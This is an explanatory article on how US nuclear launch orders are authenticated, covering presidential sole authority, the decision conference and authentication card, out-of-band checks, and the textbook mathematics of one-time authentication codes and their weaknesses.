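# How nuclear launch orders are authenticated, and whether separate checks survive automation

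## What a launch order has to prove

In the United States, an order to fire nuclear weapons begins with the president and reaches the forces as an emergency action message, a short coded message that a command centre sends to missile crews, submarines and bombers. A missile crew underground, far from the president, has a few minutes to decide whether the order is genuine, using the string of characters it received and the codes in its safe. Authentication means showing that a person or a message is what it claims to be.

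### From the president to the launch crew

Under US policy, the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons, which is known as sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president doesn't need the agreement of the military or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers may advise the president. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command". The policy dates from 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the "Chief Executive", according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a virtue of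 sole authority is that it keeps the decision out of military hands.

A launch order passes through few people between the president and the missile crews. The president chooses from a set of prepared options and identifies himself to the Pentagon's command centre with a code from his authentication card, nicknamed the "biscuit". Officers there turn the decision into an emergency action message and broadcast it. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is reportedly about 150 characters long, enough for the chosen plan, the launch time, the codes that authenticate the message and the separate unlock codes that enable the missiles. Crews then compare the authentication codes with sealed ones kept in their safes.

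All this happens fast. A missile fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) repeated Blair's estimate that land-based missiles would fire two minutes after an order and submarines after 15. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) gave somewhat longer times of two to seven minutes for land-based crews and 15 to 20 for submarines. These are outside estimates. Kehler (2017), a former head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, told the Senate in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* that many specifics of the safeguards are highly classified.

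The command centre checks the president's identity, and the crew then checks the command centre's message against the codes in its safe. A match shows that the message came from somebody with access to the right codes. The crew has to trust officers it cannot see to have confirmed that the right person answered from the card.

### Five questions about one message

An officer who calls an order "verified" could mean that they know who gave it, that nobody altered the message on its way, that the order is current, that it is lawful, or that the facts behind it are true. Authentication is designed to establish who gave the order. It can also detect alteration and show whether the order is current if its designers provided for this, but it cannot establish whether the order is lawful or the facts behind it are true.

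The clearest public definitions concerning origin come from civilian computing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), issued by the US standards institute as SP 800-63B-4, define authenticity as "the property that data originated from its purported source". This covers only where the data came from, not whether its content is sensible.

A launch order needs separate protection against alteration. A matching code authenticates the rest of the message only if the code depends on it. Otherwise, an attacker or a bad radio link could change the text and leave the code correct. NIST describes one cryptographic way to bind the two, a checksum computed with a secret key, which detects both accidental and deliberate changes.

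A message can also be genuine and intact but out of date, as when someone records yesterday's order and sends it again today. NIST notes that a digital signature protects authenticity and integrity but does not protect against this kind of replay. The usual remedy is to include in each message a time stamp or a value that is never reused, so that the receiver can recognize an old message.

An order can also become outdated if the president decides against it. Blair and colleagues imagine a president who orders a limited strike and, fearing that communications will fail, also releases unlock codes for further strikes. If the fighting then pauses, those codes still work until the National Security Agency issues new ones and someone physically carries them to each missile base and submarine. Changing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which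 need days or weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues use this hypothetical scenario to argue against relying on limited nuclear strikes, but it also shows how a crew could easily mistake an order the president once gave for one the president still wants carried out.

Military law also treats lawfulness as a separate test. Kehler told the senators that US service members must follow orders that are legal and come from appropriate authority, and must question and ultimately refuse orders that fail on either count. A crew in a launch centre can check only the order's authority, by comparing codes. Knight-Boyle points out that the crew has effectively no context from which to judge why the order came or whether an attack is under way. Kehler said senior officers resolve legal doubts for the crews before the order goes out, but it is uncertain how firmly they would do so. The Congressional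 Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. In an interview with Knight-Boyle, Kehler said he could not imagine senior officers simply carrying out an illegal order, but conceded that it was theoretically possible.

The last thing to establish is whether the information behind the order is accurate. A president who orders retaliation relies on situational reporting, which is the warnings, displays and status reports that people use to judge what is happening. The US warning system compares sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, so that people don't mistake a fault in one type of sensor for an attack. This helps a great deal, but Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty" in early warning.

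An authentic message can still be false, as an alert in Hawaii showed in January 2018. An employee of the state's emergency agency pushed the wrong button, and residents' phones and televisions announced an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 18 minutes to correct the alert by email and 38 to correct it by text message. The alert was a public warning and had no part in launching anything, but it would have satisfied the questions above. It came from the real agency, over the agency's real system, unaltered and a moment old, so a perfect authentication check would have passed it even though there was no missile.

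### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must work whenever the president orders their use and never otherwise. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, called this the always/never dilemma. "Always" matters for deterrence, because an enemy who thought a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. "Never" matters because a single detonation might start an escalation that nobody could stop. The Pentagon's statement of purpose, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), includes both ensuring authorized use and preventing unauthorized use.

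The person checking a message can make two errors, one for each demand. False rejection means failing to receive or obey a genuine order, and false acceptance means obeying an order that no authorized person gave. Most ways of reducing one error increase the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a check wrongly passes one false order in 1,000 and wrongly blocks one genuine order in 100, and that a second check has the same error rates and fails independently of the first.

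| Rule | False orders accepted | Genuine orders rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both checks must pass | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Either check is enough | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

Neither way of combining the checks reduces both kinds of error, so someone has to decide which error is worse. The answer may be different in peacetime than during an attack.

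The rules for land-based missiles contain such a decision. Five crews of two officers control a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch needs the "votes" of two crews, so one crew cannot launch alone. But Knight-Boyle notes that six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch.

Presidents have also shifted the balance. From 1957 to 1968, standing instructions code-named Furtherance provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The instructions guarded strongly against false rejection, but they also committed the country to destroying both states, no matter which had attacked. In October 1968, every adviser at a White House meeting recommended significant revisions, and President Johnson changed the instructions.

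Stricter control can also make a check weaker in practice than it looks in the manual. Feaver described a "paradox of control", in which commanders impose tight restrictions and subordinates, afraid of being unable to do their jobs, invent workarounds that the commanders may not know about. He concluded that the balance between control and flexibility needs constant management and should not be treated as solved. Blair and colleagues went further and argued that no system can both give commanders the flexibility that war requires and rule out an unauthorized launch.

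### What counts as an out-of-band check

A receiver who doubts an order can check it over a channel separate from the one that carried it. This is called an out-of-band check. "Separate" is hard to define, but NIST's guideline spells out what separation requires. NIST wrote the guideline for people logging in to computer systems, so it has no authority over nuclear forces, but the same reasoning applies.

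In NIST's scheme, a person logs in over a primary channel and also holds a device, usually a phone, that the system can address individually over an independent secondary channel. The system creates a short-lived secret, which the person must transfer from one channel to the other, for instance by reading six digits on the phone and typing them into the login page. The secret works once, and the exchange must finish within ten minutes. Both channels may end in the same device, as long as it does not leak information between them without the person's participation. Separation therefore depends on whether something on one channel can access the other, not on the number of devices.

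NIST bars email as the second channel because an attacker may need only a password to read it and may be able to intercept or reroute messages. It has also withdrawn a method in which the user compared two codes and pressed "approve". Users could approve without comparing the codes, and attackers exploited this by sending requests until a tired user accepted one. NIST concedes that the methods it still allows do not stop an impostor who persuades the user to hand over the code and immediately relays it to the real system.

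This gives a fairly exact test for a launch order. A fault or an intruder on the first channel must not be able to control the second as well. The receiver must know how to reach the sender on the second channel before the order arrives. The sender's answer must also refer to that particular order, since "yes, we sent you something" would fit any message.

Several other precautions resemble an out-of-band check but serve different purposes. Repeating a message guards against loss and static but not forgery, because anyone who can send a false order once can send it again. A backup route, such as a second radio system carrying the same broadcast, helps the order arrive when the first route fails. Comparing the two copies may also expose tampering on one route, but if the message was false when it left the command centre, both routes will deliver the same false message. A second signature shows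 that another key holder approved the order, which helps guard against one dishonest or mistaken officer. But if both signatures arrive in the same message, the receiver is still relying on a single channel, and both signers may have relied on the same wrong display.

A bank's callback to a customer passes this test. Suppose the bank receives an email, apparently from a business customer, asking it to send a large payment to a new account. J.P. Morgan defines a callback as confirming such a request by contacting the person through details already known. The clerk rings the telephone number on file instead of replying to the email. The telephone is a different channel, the bank had the number beforehand, and the clerk can ask the customer to state the amount and the destination.

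Small changes make this check fail. If the clerk dials a number printed in the email, whoever sent the email has chosen who will answer, which is why Wells Fargo warns against using contact details from the message itself. The check also fails if the thief changed the number on file last week, or if the customer's calls run through the same hacked account as the email. A clerk who asks only "did you send us a request?" may get an honest yes about some other payment. An incoming call from someone who says he is from the bank doesn't prove to the customer who is calling, whatever the caller ID shows. The FBI (2025) advises people who get such a call to hang up, verify the correct number and call it themselves.

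Even from a flawless call-back, the clerk learns only the answers to the questions asked. If a swindler posing as a supplier has already sent the customer a false invoice, the customer will truthfully confirm the amount, the account and the wish to pay, and the money will go to the swindler.

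## Confirming that the president gave the order

Officers in the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, speak to the president and judge whether the right person gave the order. Launch crews never speak to the president, and everyone below the center relies on its officers' judgement. How they reach that judgement is mostly secret. In a memo to Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) listed the governing documents, all of which he described as classified. They include an executive order, presidential and Defense Department directives and ten volumes of the chairman's emergency procedures. What is publicly known about the procedure comes from a few official sentences like his, and from retired officers and the scholars and reporters who interviewed them.

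### The decision conference

Milley wrote that a "decision conference" is "required for authentication and to verify presidential orders". He named the defense secretary, the chairman and legal counsel among the main participants, and said they meet to make sure that the president is fully informed and to discuss whether the strike would be legal and proportionate. This is the firmest public statement on the subject, because a serving chairman signed it. The meeting he described combines authentication, in which the participants establish that the president is speaking, with advice on what the president wants to do.

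The remaining detail comes mainly from Knight-Boyle's interviews with two former insiders, Kehler and Weaver. If sensors pick up a possible attack, officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people, ending with the president. To reach him, the command centre contacts the White House Military Office, which finds him and connects him to a secure channel. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would skip the intermediate steps and call him at once. The call becomes a formal decision conference when the president wants to discuss nuclear options. Weaver says that the officer in charge of the command centre, the deputy director for operations, starts and runs the conference.

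When the command centre contacts the president, it goes through an office it already knows how to reach, which works much like a call-back. When the president calls unprompted, the officers must rely more on the card and on their own questions. Kehler said that the steps would look much the same in either case, but that without missiles in the air the officers could take their time. As head of Strategic Command, he would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was calling him about nuclear weapons. Officers with that much time could in principle also call back through the White House.

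### The challenge and the card

Blair and colleagues gave the fullest description of the identity check. The duty officer in the command centre reads out a sequence of letters. The president cracks open the authentication card and gives the corresponding response. If it matches, the officers take it as proof that they are dealing with the president or, if he is dead, the next survivor in the chain of command.

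Blair had been a missile launch officer, but his account of the challenge isn't official. The Congressional Research Service claims less. In its current summary, the president identifies himself with "codes unique to him", which are "reportedly" on the card. Earlier versions of the summary didn't include the word "reportedly". Published accounts also differ on where the card is. The Congressional Research Service says the president carries it at all times, while Blair and colleagues wrote that a military aide may have it instead. Knight-Boyle reports that it can travel in the "football", the briefcase of strike plans and communications equipment that an officer carries near the president, but that some presidents prefer to keep the card on them.

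Having the officer speak first guards against replay if the officer chooses different letters each time. Blair and colleagues did not describe how the officer chooses them.

A correct reply shows that the person on the line can read a valid card, but it doesn't confirm which strike he wants. An officer could correctly identify the president, mishear his choice, and send an authentic order for the wrong attack. The president's choice therefore needs its own confirmation before anyone drafts the message.

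Knight-Boyle estimates that the command centre could draft and send the emergency action message within a minute of hearing the president's order. Accounts differ on whether another headquarters handles the order before it reaches the firing crews. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which implements it by preparing the weapons. Blair maintained that it was supposed to go straight from the Pentagon's war room to the crews. If he was right, nobody outside that room could question the president's identification before the crews had the message.

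### Whether the defense secretary must confirm the order

Some official texts seem to put a second person between the president and the military. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2021 that the defense secretary would "possibly contribute to the process" by confirming that the order came from the president. It added that an officer in the command centre could do this instead, so even by this account the secretary's confirmation was not required. The sentence about the secretary was still in the May 2024 version but is missing from the current one, which lists bills from 2025.

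The best evidence that the defense secretary has a compulsory role is a Pentagon directive whose unclassified text dates from 1974, quoted in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017). The directive defined the national command authorities as the president and the defense secretary, or their stand-ins, and set a chain of command from the president to the secretary and then through the Joint Chiefs. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, had conceded in an earlier article that the secretary might be a necessary link. Later versions of the directive appear to be classified, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2014.

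Blair told Wellerstein that this reading was wrong. He thought the directive was mainly an attempt by David Packard, then deputy defense secretary, to get the services to spend money on national command centres that could survive an attack. In a launch, he said, the defense secretary was only an adviser, like the secretary of state, and the president might not ask his opinion at all.

Wellerstein wanted a document to support Blair's account and found one in the U.S. Air Force's 2015 doctrine, *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*. Under that doctrine, the president's order goes "via the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff" to the commanders and then to the forces, without passing through the secretary of defense. William Perry, a former defense secretary, told Wellerstein and his colleagues that a secretary would presumably give advice, but that his objection would have no legal or practical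 force. Wellerstein also checked the citations behind an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service's summary. He found at best a plausible interpretation of the 1974 directive and at worst repetition of what others had asserted.

Blair, Perry and Wellerstein have the better case, because the doctrine they cite is more recent and Perry had been secretary of defense. But that doctrine describes the route of an order and is less clear about who authenticates it. Milley's later memo lists the secretary first among the participants in the conference that authenticates the order. The doctrine and the memo are consistent if the secretary is meant to be on the call but the order doesn't depend on him. Knight-Boyle supports this reading, noting that any of the president's top advisers might be unreachable in an emergency and that the president is free to ignore those who do join.

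Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the secretary's consent can't be relied on as a check. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, was so worried by President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. This instruction would probably have been unnecessary if every order already required the defense secretary's consent. In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill that would require the secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a nuclear first strike was valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, had proposed something similar in 2017, with the attorney general certifying legality and an exemption for "conditions of enemy attack". Knight-Boyle objects that such rules would in practice let unelected officials veto the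 president's order, and that arguments about whether the exemption applied could slow a response or confuse the people carrying it out.

An order that passes "via the Chairman" may not have to reach the chairman himself, who could be asleep at the time. When Wellerstein presented his findings at Harvard, two listeners, one of them an Air Force officer, told him that "the Chairman" in doctrine often means the chairman's staff.

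The only human check on the president's identity that can be relied on is the one made by the officer running the conference, with the staff around him. A secretary of defense who joined the call would be valuable because he knows the president well and could ask him things a duty officer would not. But he would be listening to the same line as everyone else. To provide a check independent of that line, he would have to be in the room with the president or reach him by a different route.

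### Lost cards

The check also depends on the president having his card, and presidents have reportedly mislaid it. The best-known case followed the shooting of President Reagan in 1981. According to Knight-Boyle, Reagan was separated from the aide with the football, and hospital staff removed his clothes and threw them away with the card in his trousers. The FBI later recovered it from a hospital bin. Knight-Boyle relies on a 2014 article in *Smithsonian Magazine*, so the account is second-hand, but it is specific about the place, the date and the agency that recovered the card.

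The evidence about President Clinton is thinner. He "reportedly" lost his codes for months, in Knight-Boyle's words, and she cites a *Business Insider* article from 2018. The story goes back at least to the 2010 memoir of General Hugh Shelton, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs in Clinton's last years, which makes it a senior officer's recollection a decade later. It also fits badly with another published detail. Knight-Boyle reports that a machine at the National Security Agency generates the card's code daily. If somebody also handed the president a new card every day, a missing one could hardly go unnoticed for months. Perhaps the cards changed less often than the codes, or the practice was different then, or the loss was shorter than the story has it. (A third tale, that President Carter sent his codes to the dry cleaners in a suit jacket, is only a rumour.)

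A missing card could lead officers to reject a real order or accept a false one, the two failures in the always/never dilemma. Rejecting a real order is the more immediate danger, because a president without his card can't answer the challenge. In 1981 the football was out of reach too. Accepting a false order is less likely, because a stranger who found the card would still have to get onto the secure call and convince people who know the president. That risk is greater if nobody knows the card is missing, since officers would go on trusting its codes.

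### What the card adds to a familiar voice

The people on the call will usually recognize the president's voice, but AI imitation has made a familiar voice much weaker evidence of who is speaking than it used to be. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending AI-generated voice messages. That July the State Department told its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style. According to press reports of the department's cable, the impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and had left voicemails for at least two people on the messaging app Signal.

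These approaches show that a convincing voice is, by itself, weak proof of who is speaking, even when the listener holds high office and has good reason to be careful. They came through ordinary phones and apps, to people who had no code to ask for, so they are not evidence that anybody could fool the command centre.

The response on the president's card is secret and can be replaced if someone copies it, whereas his voice is widely broadcast and cannot be replaced. The response is also easier to judge. An officer who knows the president only from television may be unsure whether a strained voice on a poor line is his, but can tell at once whether the response is correct. This helps the officer recognize a genuine president who is hoarse or injured, as well as detect an impostor.

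The president's voice still helps, because it makes a stolen card harder to use. As imitations improve, the voice offers less protection and authentication depends more on the card and the secure line, so the stories about hospital bins and lost codes matter more than they used to.

### Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when he asked how he could know that a launch order from the president was legal, considered and sane. He wasn't satisfied with the answers and kept asking, and the Air Force forced him out. Wellerstein, who helped interview Hering for a 2017 radio programme and read his 1973 journal, says that establishing exactly what he had asked took work. Most people know the question from a later writer's paraphrase, which Schneier (2011) quoted in *Authenticating the Authenticators* from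 an article about how a crewman can know that an order "is lawful, legitimate, and comes from a sane president".

Improving the card would not have resolved Hering's worry, because the order he had in mind comes from the real president, who answers the challenge correctly, and every later check succeeds as it should. Schneier, who writes about computer security, remarked that any chain of authentication "ultimately rests on trust", and here that means trust in the president. Wellerstein points out that the Pentagon continuously evaluates the people who handle nuclear weapons, including their medical fitness, but that as far as he can tell nobody does the same for the president.

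Only the people on the call with the president could act on Hering's worry, and former officials and outside scholars disagree about how far to rely on them. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that an officer who saw no reason for the order should tell the president "we need more information". Wellerstein believes that officers would somehow avoid carrying out an obviously deranged order, but he has little faith that they would stop a merely rash one. He notes that Air Force doctrine treats the decision to use nuclear weapons as "always" political, not military, which discourages officers from second-guessing it. Weaver isn't very worried about a president who goes mad in peacetime, but he told Knight-Boyle that there isn't much protection against one who behaves erratically in a war. By then there are plausible reasons to discuss nuclear weapons, and the president could easily answer Kehler's questions.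 A sane president acting on a false warning would also have plausible reasons and ready answers.

### Milley's instruction to the command centre

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, telephoned General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, about President Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley later told senators in *Statement of General Mark A. Milley* (Milley, 2021) that he had assured her that the president "doesn't launch them alone". After the call, he gathered several senior officers, including the watch officer from the command centre, to "refresh on these procedures", and told the acting defense secretary about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command.

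Bob Woodward and Robert Costa give a more dramatic account in their book *Peril*. According to a press report that Nuclear Watch New Mexico reposted as *Woodward/Costa book*, Milley told the officers in charge of the command centre not to take orders from anyone unless he was involved. He then looked each of them in the eye and had them confirm aloud that they understood. Woodward and Costa write that he considered this an oath.

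Milley's words, as the book quotes them, are milder than its summary. He told the officers to follow the procedure "no matter what you are told" and added, "I'm part of that procedure." The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* also quotes him telling them to make sure that "the right people are on the net". These statements could be a reminder of existing rules. The fact-check *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) found that Defense Department guidelines do include the chairman in the discussion before a decision. Milley's memo cites a plan, signed by Trump, that routes messages from the president to the combatant commanders through the chairman "unless otherwise directed".

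The two versions differ in those last three words. A president could have directed otherwise by telling the command centre to leave Milley off the call. Officers following the ordinary rules would then have gone ahead without him, but officers who took the book's version literally would have held up a genuine order from a correctly identified president until Milley, an adviser with no legal power over it, came on the line. Knight-Boyle argues that the officers were under no obligation to follow Milley's instruction, and that he might have been able to do little to stop an order even if they had called him.

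## How a code shows where a message came from

Once the officers in the command centre accept that the president gave an order, they pass it to crews who can't hear his voice or see his card, so the crews check a code instead. In the simplest arrangement, the sender and the receiver share a secret key that determines the code for each order. Without the key, an outsider can only guess the code, so a message with the right code very probably came from someone who had the key.

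An authentication code is one-time if the sender and receiver use each key only once. The needs of nuclear command drove the development of the theory of these codes, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook (Anderson, 2020). Gustavus Simmons, who worked out much of the theory, was a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The mathematics applies equally to bank transfers and doesn't reveal the format of any real launch message.

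### Two orders and four keys

Suppose a sender needs only two orders, "hold" and "go", and sends each with a one-digit code, 0 or 1. There are four ways to assign codes to the two orders, and each way is a key. The sender and receiver secretly pick one of the four keys at random.

| Key | Code for "hold" | Code for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

If they picked key 2, a genuine order to go arrives as "go 1", and the receiver rejects "go 0".

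An outsider who knows this table but not the key can try to cheat in two ways. One is impersonation, where he invents a message when nobody has sent one. "Go 1" is correct under two of the four keys, 2 and 4, so it works half the time. Any other invented message has the same chance.

The other attack is substitution, in which he intercepts a genuine message and delivers a different one in its place. If he sees "hold 0", he knows the key is 1 or 2. The code for "go" is 0 under key 1 and 1 under key 2, so he still has to guess, and he still succeeds half the time.

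Simmons (1990), in *A Cartesian Product Construction for Unconditionally Secure Authentication Codes that Permit Arbitration*, used an equivalent code to report a coin toss. He noted that the odds stay at one half even if the outsider knows that one result is much more likely than the other. This is useful for a system that sends "hold" every day and may never send "go".

The secret key is essential. The check digit at the end of a credit card number also depends on the digits before it, but anyone can calculate it without a key. It therefore catches typing mistakes but not forgeries.

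A code can also protect well against invented messages but not against altered ones. In Anderson's example, a commander sends a number between 000 and 999 that means either "Attack Russia" or "Attack China". The key determines which order is even and which is odd, and what remainder a genuine number leaves when divided by 337. An outsider who makes up a number has a 1 in 337 chance of getting the remainder right. But if he intercepts the number 12, meaning Russia, he can add 337 and send 349, which is certain to be accepted as an order to attack China because it is odd and leaves the same remainder.

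*Authentication Theory/Coding Theory* (Simmons, 1985) gives a smaller example with four keys. An invented message is accepted half the time, as in the table above. But an eavesdropper who knows which order he has intercepted can work out the key and substitute another order that is certain to be accepted. If he doesn't know which order it is, his chance of success falls to one half, so the code's protection against substitution depends partly on keeping the order secret.

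### How many keys are enough

Longer codes are harder to guess, but only if there are enough keys behind them. Simmons proved lower limits on how often an outsider succeeds, which Johansson, in *Lecture 15*, a set of slides from Lund University, states compactly. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let *a* be the number of bits that a message reveals about the key, on average, and *b* the number of bits that the outsider still doesn't know after seeing the message. Then:

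- an invented message succeeds with probability at least 1/2ᵃ;
- an altered message succeeds with probability at least 1/2ᵇ.

A code resists invented messages better when its genuine messages reveal more about the key. A guessed message is likely to fail only if it would be invalid under most keys. But then an eavesdropper who sees a genuine message can also rule out most keys. In the toy code, the key contains two bits. A message reveals one and leaves one unknown, so both limits are one half. In Anderson's example, an outsider who sees one message and knows what it means learns the whole key, so *b* is zero and the limit for altered messages is 1, or certainty.

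Because *a* and *b* add up to all the uncertainty in the key, the product of the two probabilities is at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, which is 1/K when there are K equally likely keys. The larger probability must therefore be at least 1/√K, so in any code the outsider's better deception succeeds with at least that probability. Simmons credited this square-root bound to Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, who had found it in 1974 under slightly narrower conditions. For four keys the bound is one half, so no four-key code can beat the one in the table.

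To keep the chance of deception to one in a million, √K must be at least a million, so K must be at least 10¹², or a trillion. That takes a key of about 40 bits, or 12 random decimal digits. An outsider would have a one in a trillion chance of guessing the whole key, but he needs to guess only one code that works. Cutting the chance of deception to one in a billion would take 10¹⁸ keys, or a key of about 60 bits, which would still fit on a slip of paper.

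Johansson gives a formula that achieves the bound. The order is a number *s*, and the key is two secret numbers, *e₁* and *e₂*. The code is the remainder when *e₁* + *s* × *e₂* is divided by a fixed prime number *q*. There are *q*² keys, and either deception succeeds one time in *q*. If *q* is 2, the formula produces the toy code. If *q* is a prime just above a million, it meets the one-in-a-million target and allows about a million different orders.

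The more possible orders there are, the longer the key must be for the code to stay as strong as the bound allows. Ostrev's *An introduction to the theory of unconditionally secure message authentication* describes a method that avoids this. The sender and receiver exchange several messages, and the length of the key then depends only on the level of security they want. This requires the receiver to reply, and some receivers may only be able to listen.

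### What the odds depend on

These odds hold even if the outsider has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the method except the key, which is why mathematicians call such codes unconditionally secure. The term is a little misleading, because the odds also depend on the key being random, used only once, and known only to the sender and receiver. In his 1985 paper, Simmons also assumed that the two "trust each other completely", and conceded that this is often unrealistic, especially in business.

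The odds also apply only to a single attempt. In the toy code, an outsider who can send both "go 0" and "go 1" will have one accepted. With a one-in-a-million code, a thousand attempts would give him a chance of about one in a thousand. The receiver therefore needs a rule for what to do after rejecting a message. One option is to abandon the key, but an outsider could then use up the keys by sending invalid messages.

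Adding receivers that share a key makes forgery easier. If ten stations share one, any of them can write a message that the other nine will accept, and a thief can steal the key from any of the ten.

Many practical systems give up unconditional security for convenience. With a message authentication code, the keyed checksum mentioned earlier, the same key can protect many messages, but an enemy with enough computing power could break it. Simmons (1986), in *The Practice of Authentication*, illustrated the difference with two parties reporting a coin toss under the Data Encryption Standard, then the US government's standard cipher, which has 2⁵⁶ keys. By the square-root bound, an outsider should be able to succeed at least four times in a billion, but a random guess would work only about once in 10¹⁹ attempts.

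Simmons explained why the system seemed safer than the mathematical limit permitted. One intercepted message almost always fits only one key, so an outsider with unlimited computing power could find that key and then cheat with near certainty. In 1986 that search was impractical, but by the late 1990s purpose-built machines could search every key in days. Faster computers do not improve an outsider's odds against a one-time code in this way.

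### Sending an old message again

An outsider who records "go 1" can play it back later without guessing the code. The copy will pass every time if the receiver is still using key 2. A longer code would not help, because he copies all of it.

The standard mathematics leaves out this kind of replay. Simmons analyzed only an outsider who acts before the first genuine message or replaces it. He noted that for later messages a designer has to add a special rule, or the outsider can send one he has already seen. The definition of security in Black's *Authenticated Encryption* also doesn't count replaying an old message as a successful attack, so a system can meet the definition and still accept a replayed order. In his more practical paper of 1986, Simmons included checking for repetition in authentication, which is closer to what a receiver needs.

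Reusing a key can also let an outsider compose new orders. In the toy code, if he sees "hold 0" on Monday and "go 1" on Tuesday under the same key, he knows it is key 2 and can send any order he likes on Wednesday. Larger codes can fail in the same way. Suppose that, in Johansson's formula with *q* equal to 11, the outsider sees order 2 with code 2 and order 4 with code 1. The order has changed by 2 and the code by −1, which is the same as 10 when only remainders after division by 11 count. So *e₂* must be 5, and *e₁* must then be 3. The same algebra would recover a 40-bit key.

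Crossing off each key after use prevents replays only if the sender and receiver agree on which keys they have used. If the receiver's radio was down when the genuine message went out, he will accept a recording played the next day, because it is the first copy he has received. A time stamp would expose the recording if the code also covers the time stamp. If the receiver can transmit, he can instead send a new random challenge, much as the duty officer challenges the president. Commanders often repeat a genuine message to make sure it arrives, so the receiver must also recognize a repeat as the same order, not a new one.

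### When the sender might cheat

A shared key protects the two people who have it from everyone else but not from each other, because whoever can check a code can also produce one. Simmons compared the situation to a stockbroker and a customer. The customer might order a purchase, lose money and deny having placed the order. The broker might make an unauthorized trade and claim that the customer ordered it. In either case, the honest party would know the other was lying but couldn't prove it to anyone else.

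In 1990 Simmons published one-time codes that let a third party, the arbiter, settle such disputes. In his smallest example, each order has four possible codes. The receiver secretly chooses which two he will accept from a list of permitted pairs, and tells the arbiter. The arbiter picks one of the two at random and tells only the sender to use it.

This arrangement leaves everyone except the arbiter uncertain about something:

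- An outsider doesn't know which two of the four codes the receiver will accept.
- The receiver knows both acceptable codes but not which one the sender has, so if he fakes an order he has an even chance of choosing a code the arbiter will reject.
- The sender knows one acceptable code. To send an order and deny it later, he needs the other one, and the permitted pairs leave him two equally likely candidates.

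Simmons counted five deceptions, including four in which either the outsider or the receiver cheats before or after a genuine message. Each of the five succeeds exactly half the time.

Larger versions reduce these odds but require more possible codes. To keep any deception's chance of success to about one in a million, each order needs roughly a trillion possible codes, compared with about a million when the sender and receiver trust each other. The arbiter also has to be completely trustworthy, since he knows every code the receiver will accept and could always impersonate the sender successfully. Other mathematicians have divided the job among several arbiters so that no single one has to be completely trusted, but the participants must then exchange much more secret material beforehand.

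An arbiter might establish after a false launch whether the command centre or the crew was to blame, but the crew needs to know whether the order is genuine before it acts. Arbitration also doesn't stop a sender who doesn't mind being blamed. He can send "go" with the code the arbiter gave him, and the message will pass every check even though the president ordered nothing.

This may be why soldiers, according to Anderson's 2008 edition, generally worry little about senders who later deny their messages. His exception is treaties, where a country might disown a message by claiming that a defector had leaked its key.

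A better safeguard against a dishonest sender is to split the key. One person can hold a random number and another the number that, added to it, gives the key, so neither can compose a message alone. In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently devised more flexible schemes. In Anderson's imaginary British example, any two cabinet ministers or any three generals could together recover a code that arms a weapon. These schemes protect against one dishonest person, but if everyone types their numbers into the same computer, that computer has the whole key.

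### Who or what touches the secret

Simmons described a paper-based procedure that was common in the US military in the 1980s. The National Security Agency produced short random codes in matching sealed packets that showed whether anyone had opened them. To send a message, an officer opened a packet, added its code to the end of the text and encrypted both. The receiver decrypted the message, opened the matching packet and compared the two codes. If the code contained *r* bits, an outsider who couldn't break the encryption had a 1 in 2ʳ chance of getting a forged message accepted.

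The printed code in this procedure is random, so only the encryption ties it to the order. The procedure depends on two secrets, the printed code and one in a cipher machine. The printed code stays out of computers until the sender opens the packet, and a person at the receiving end can compare it by eye, as launch crews do with the codes in their safes.

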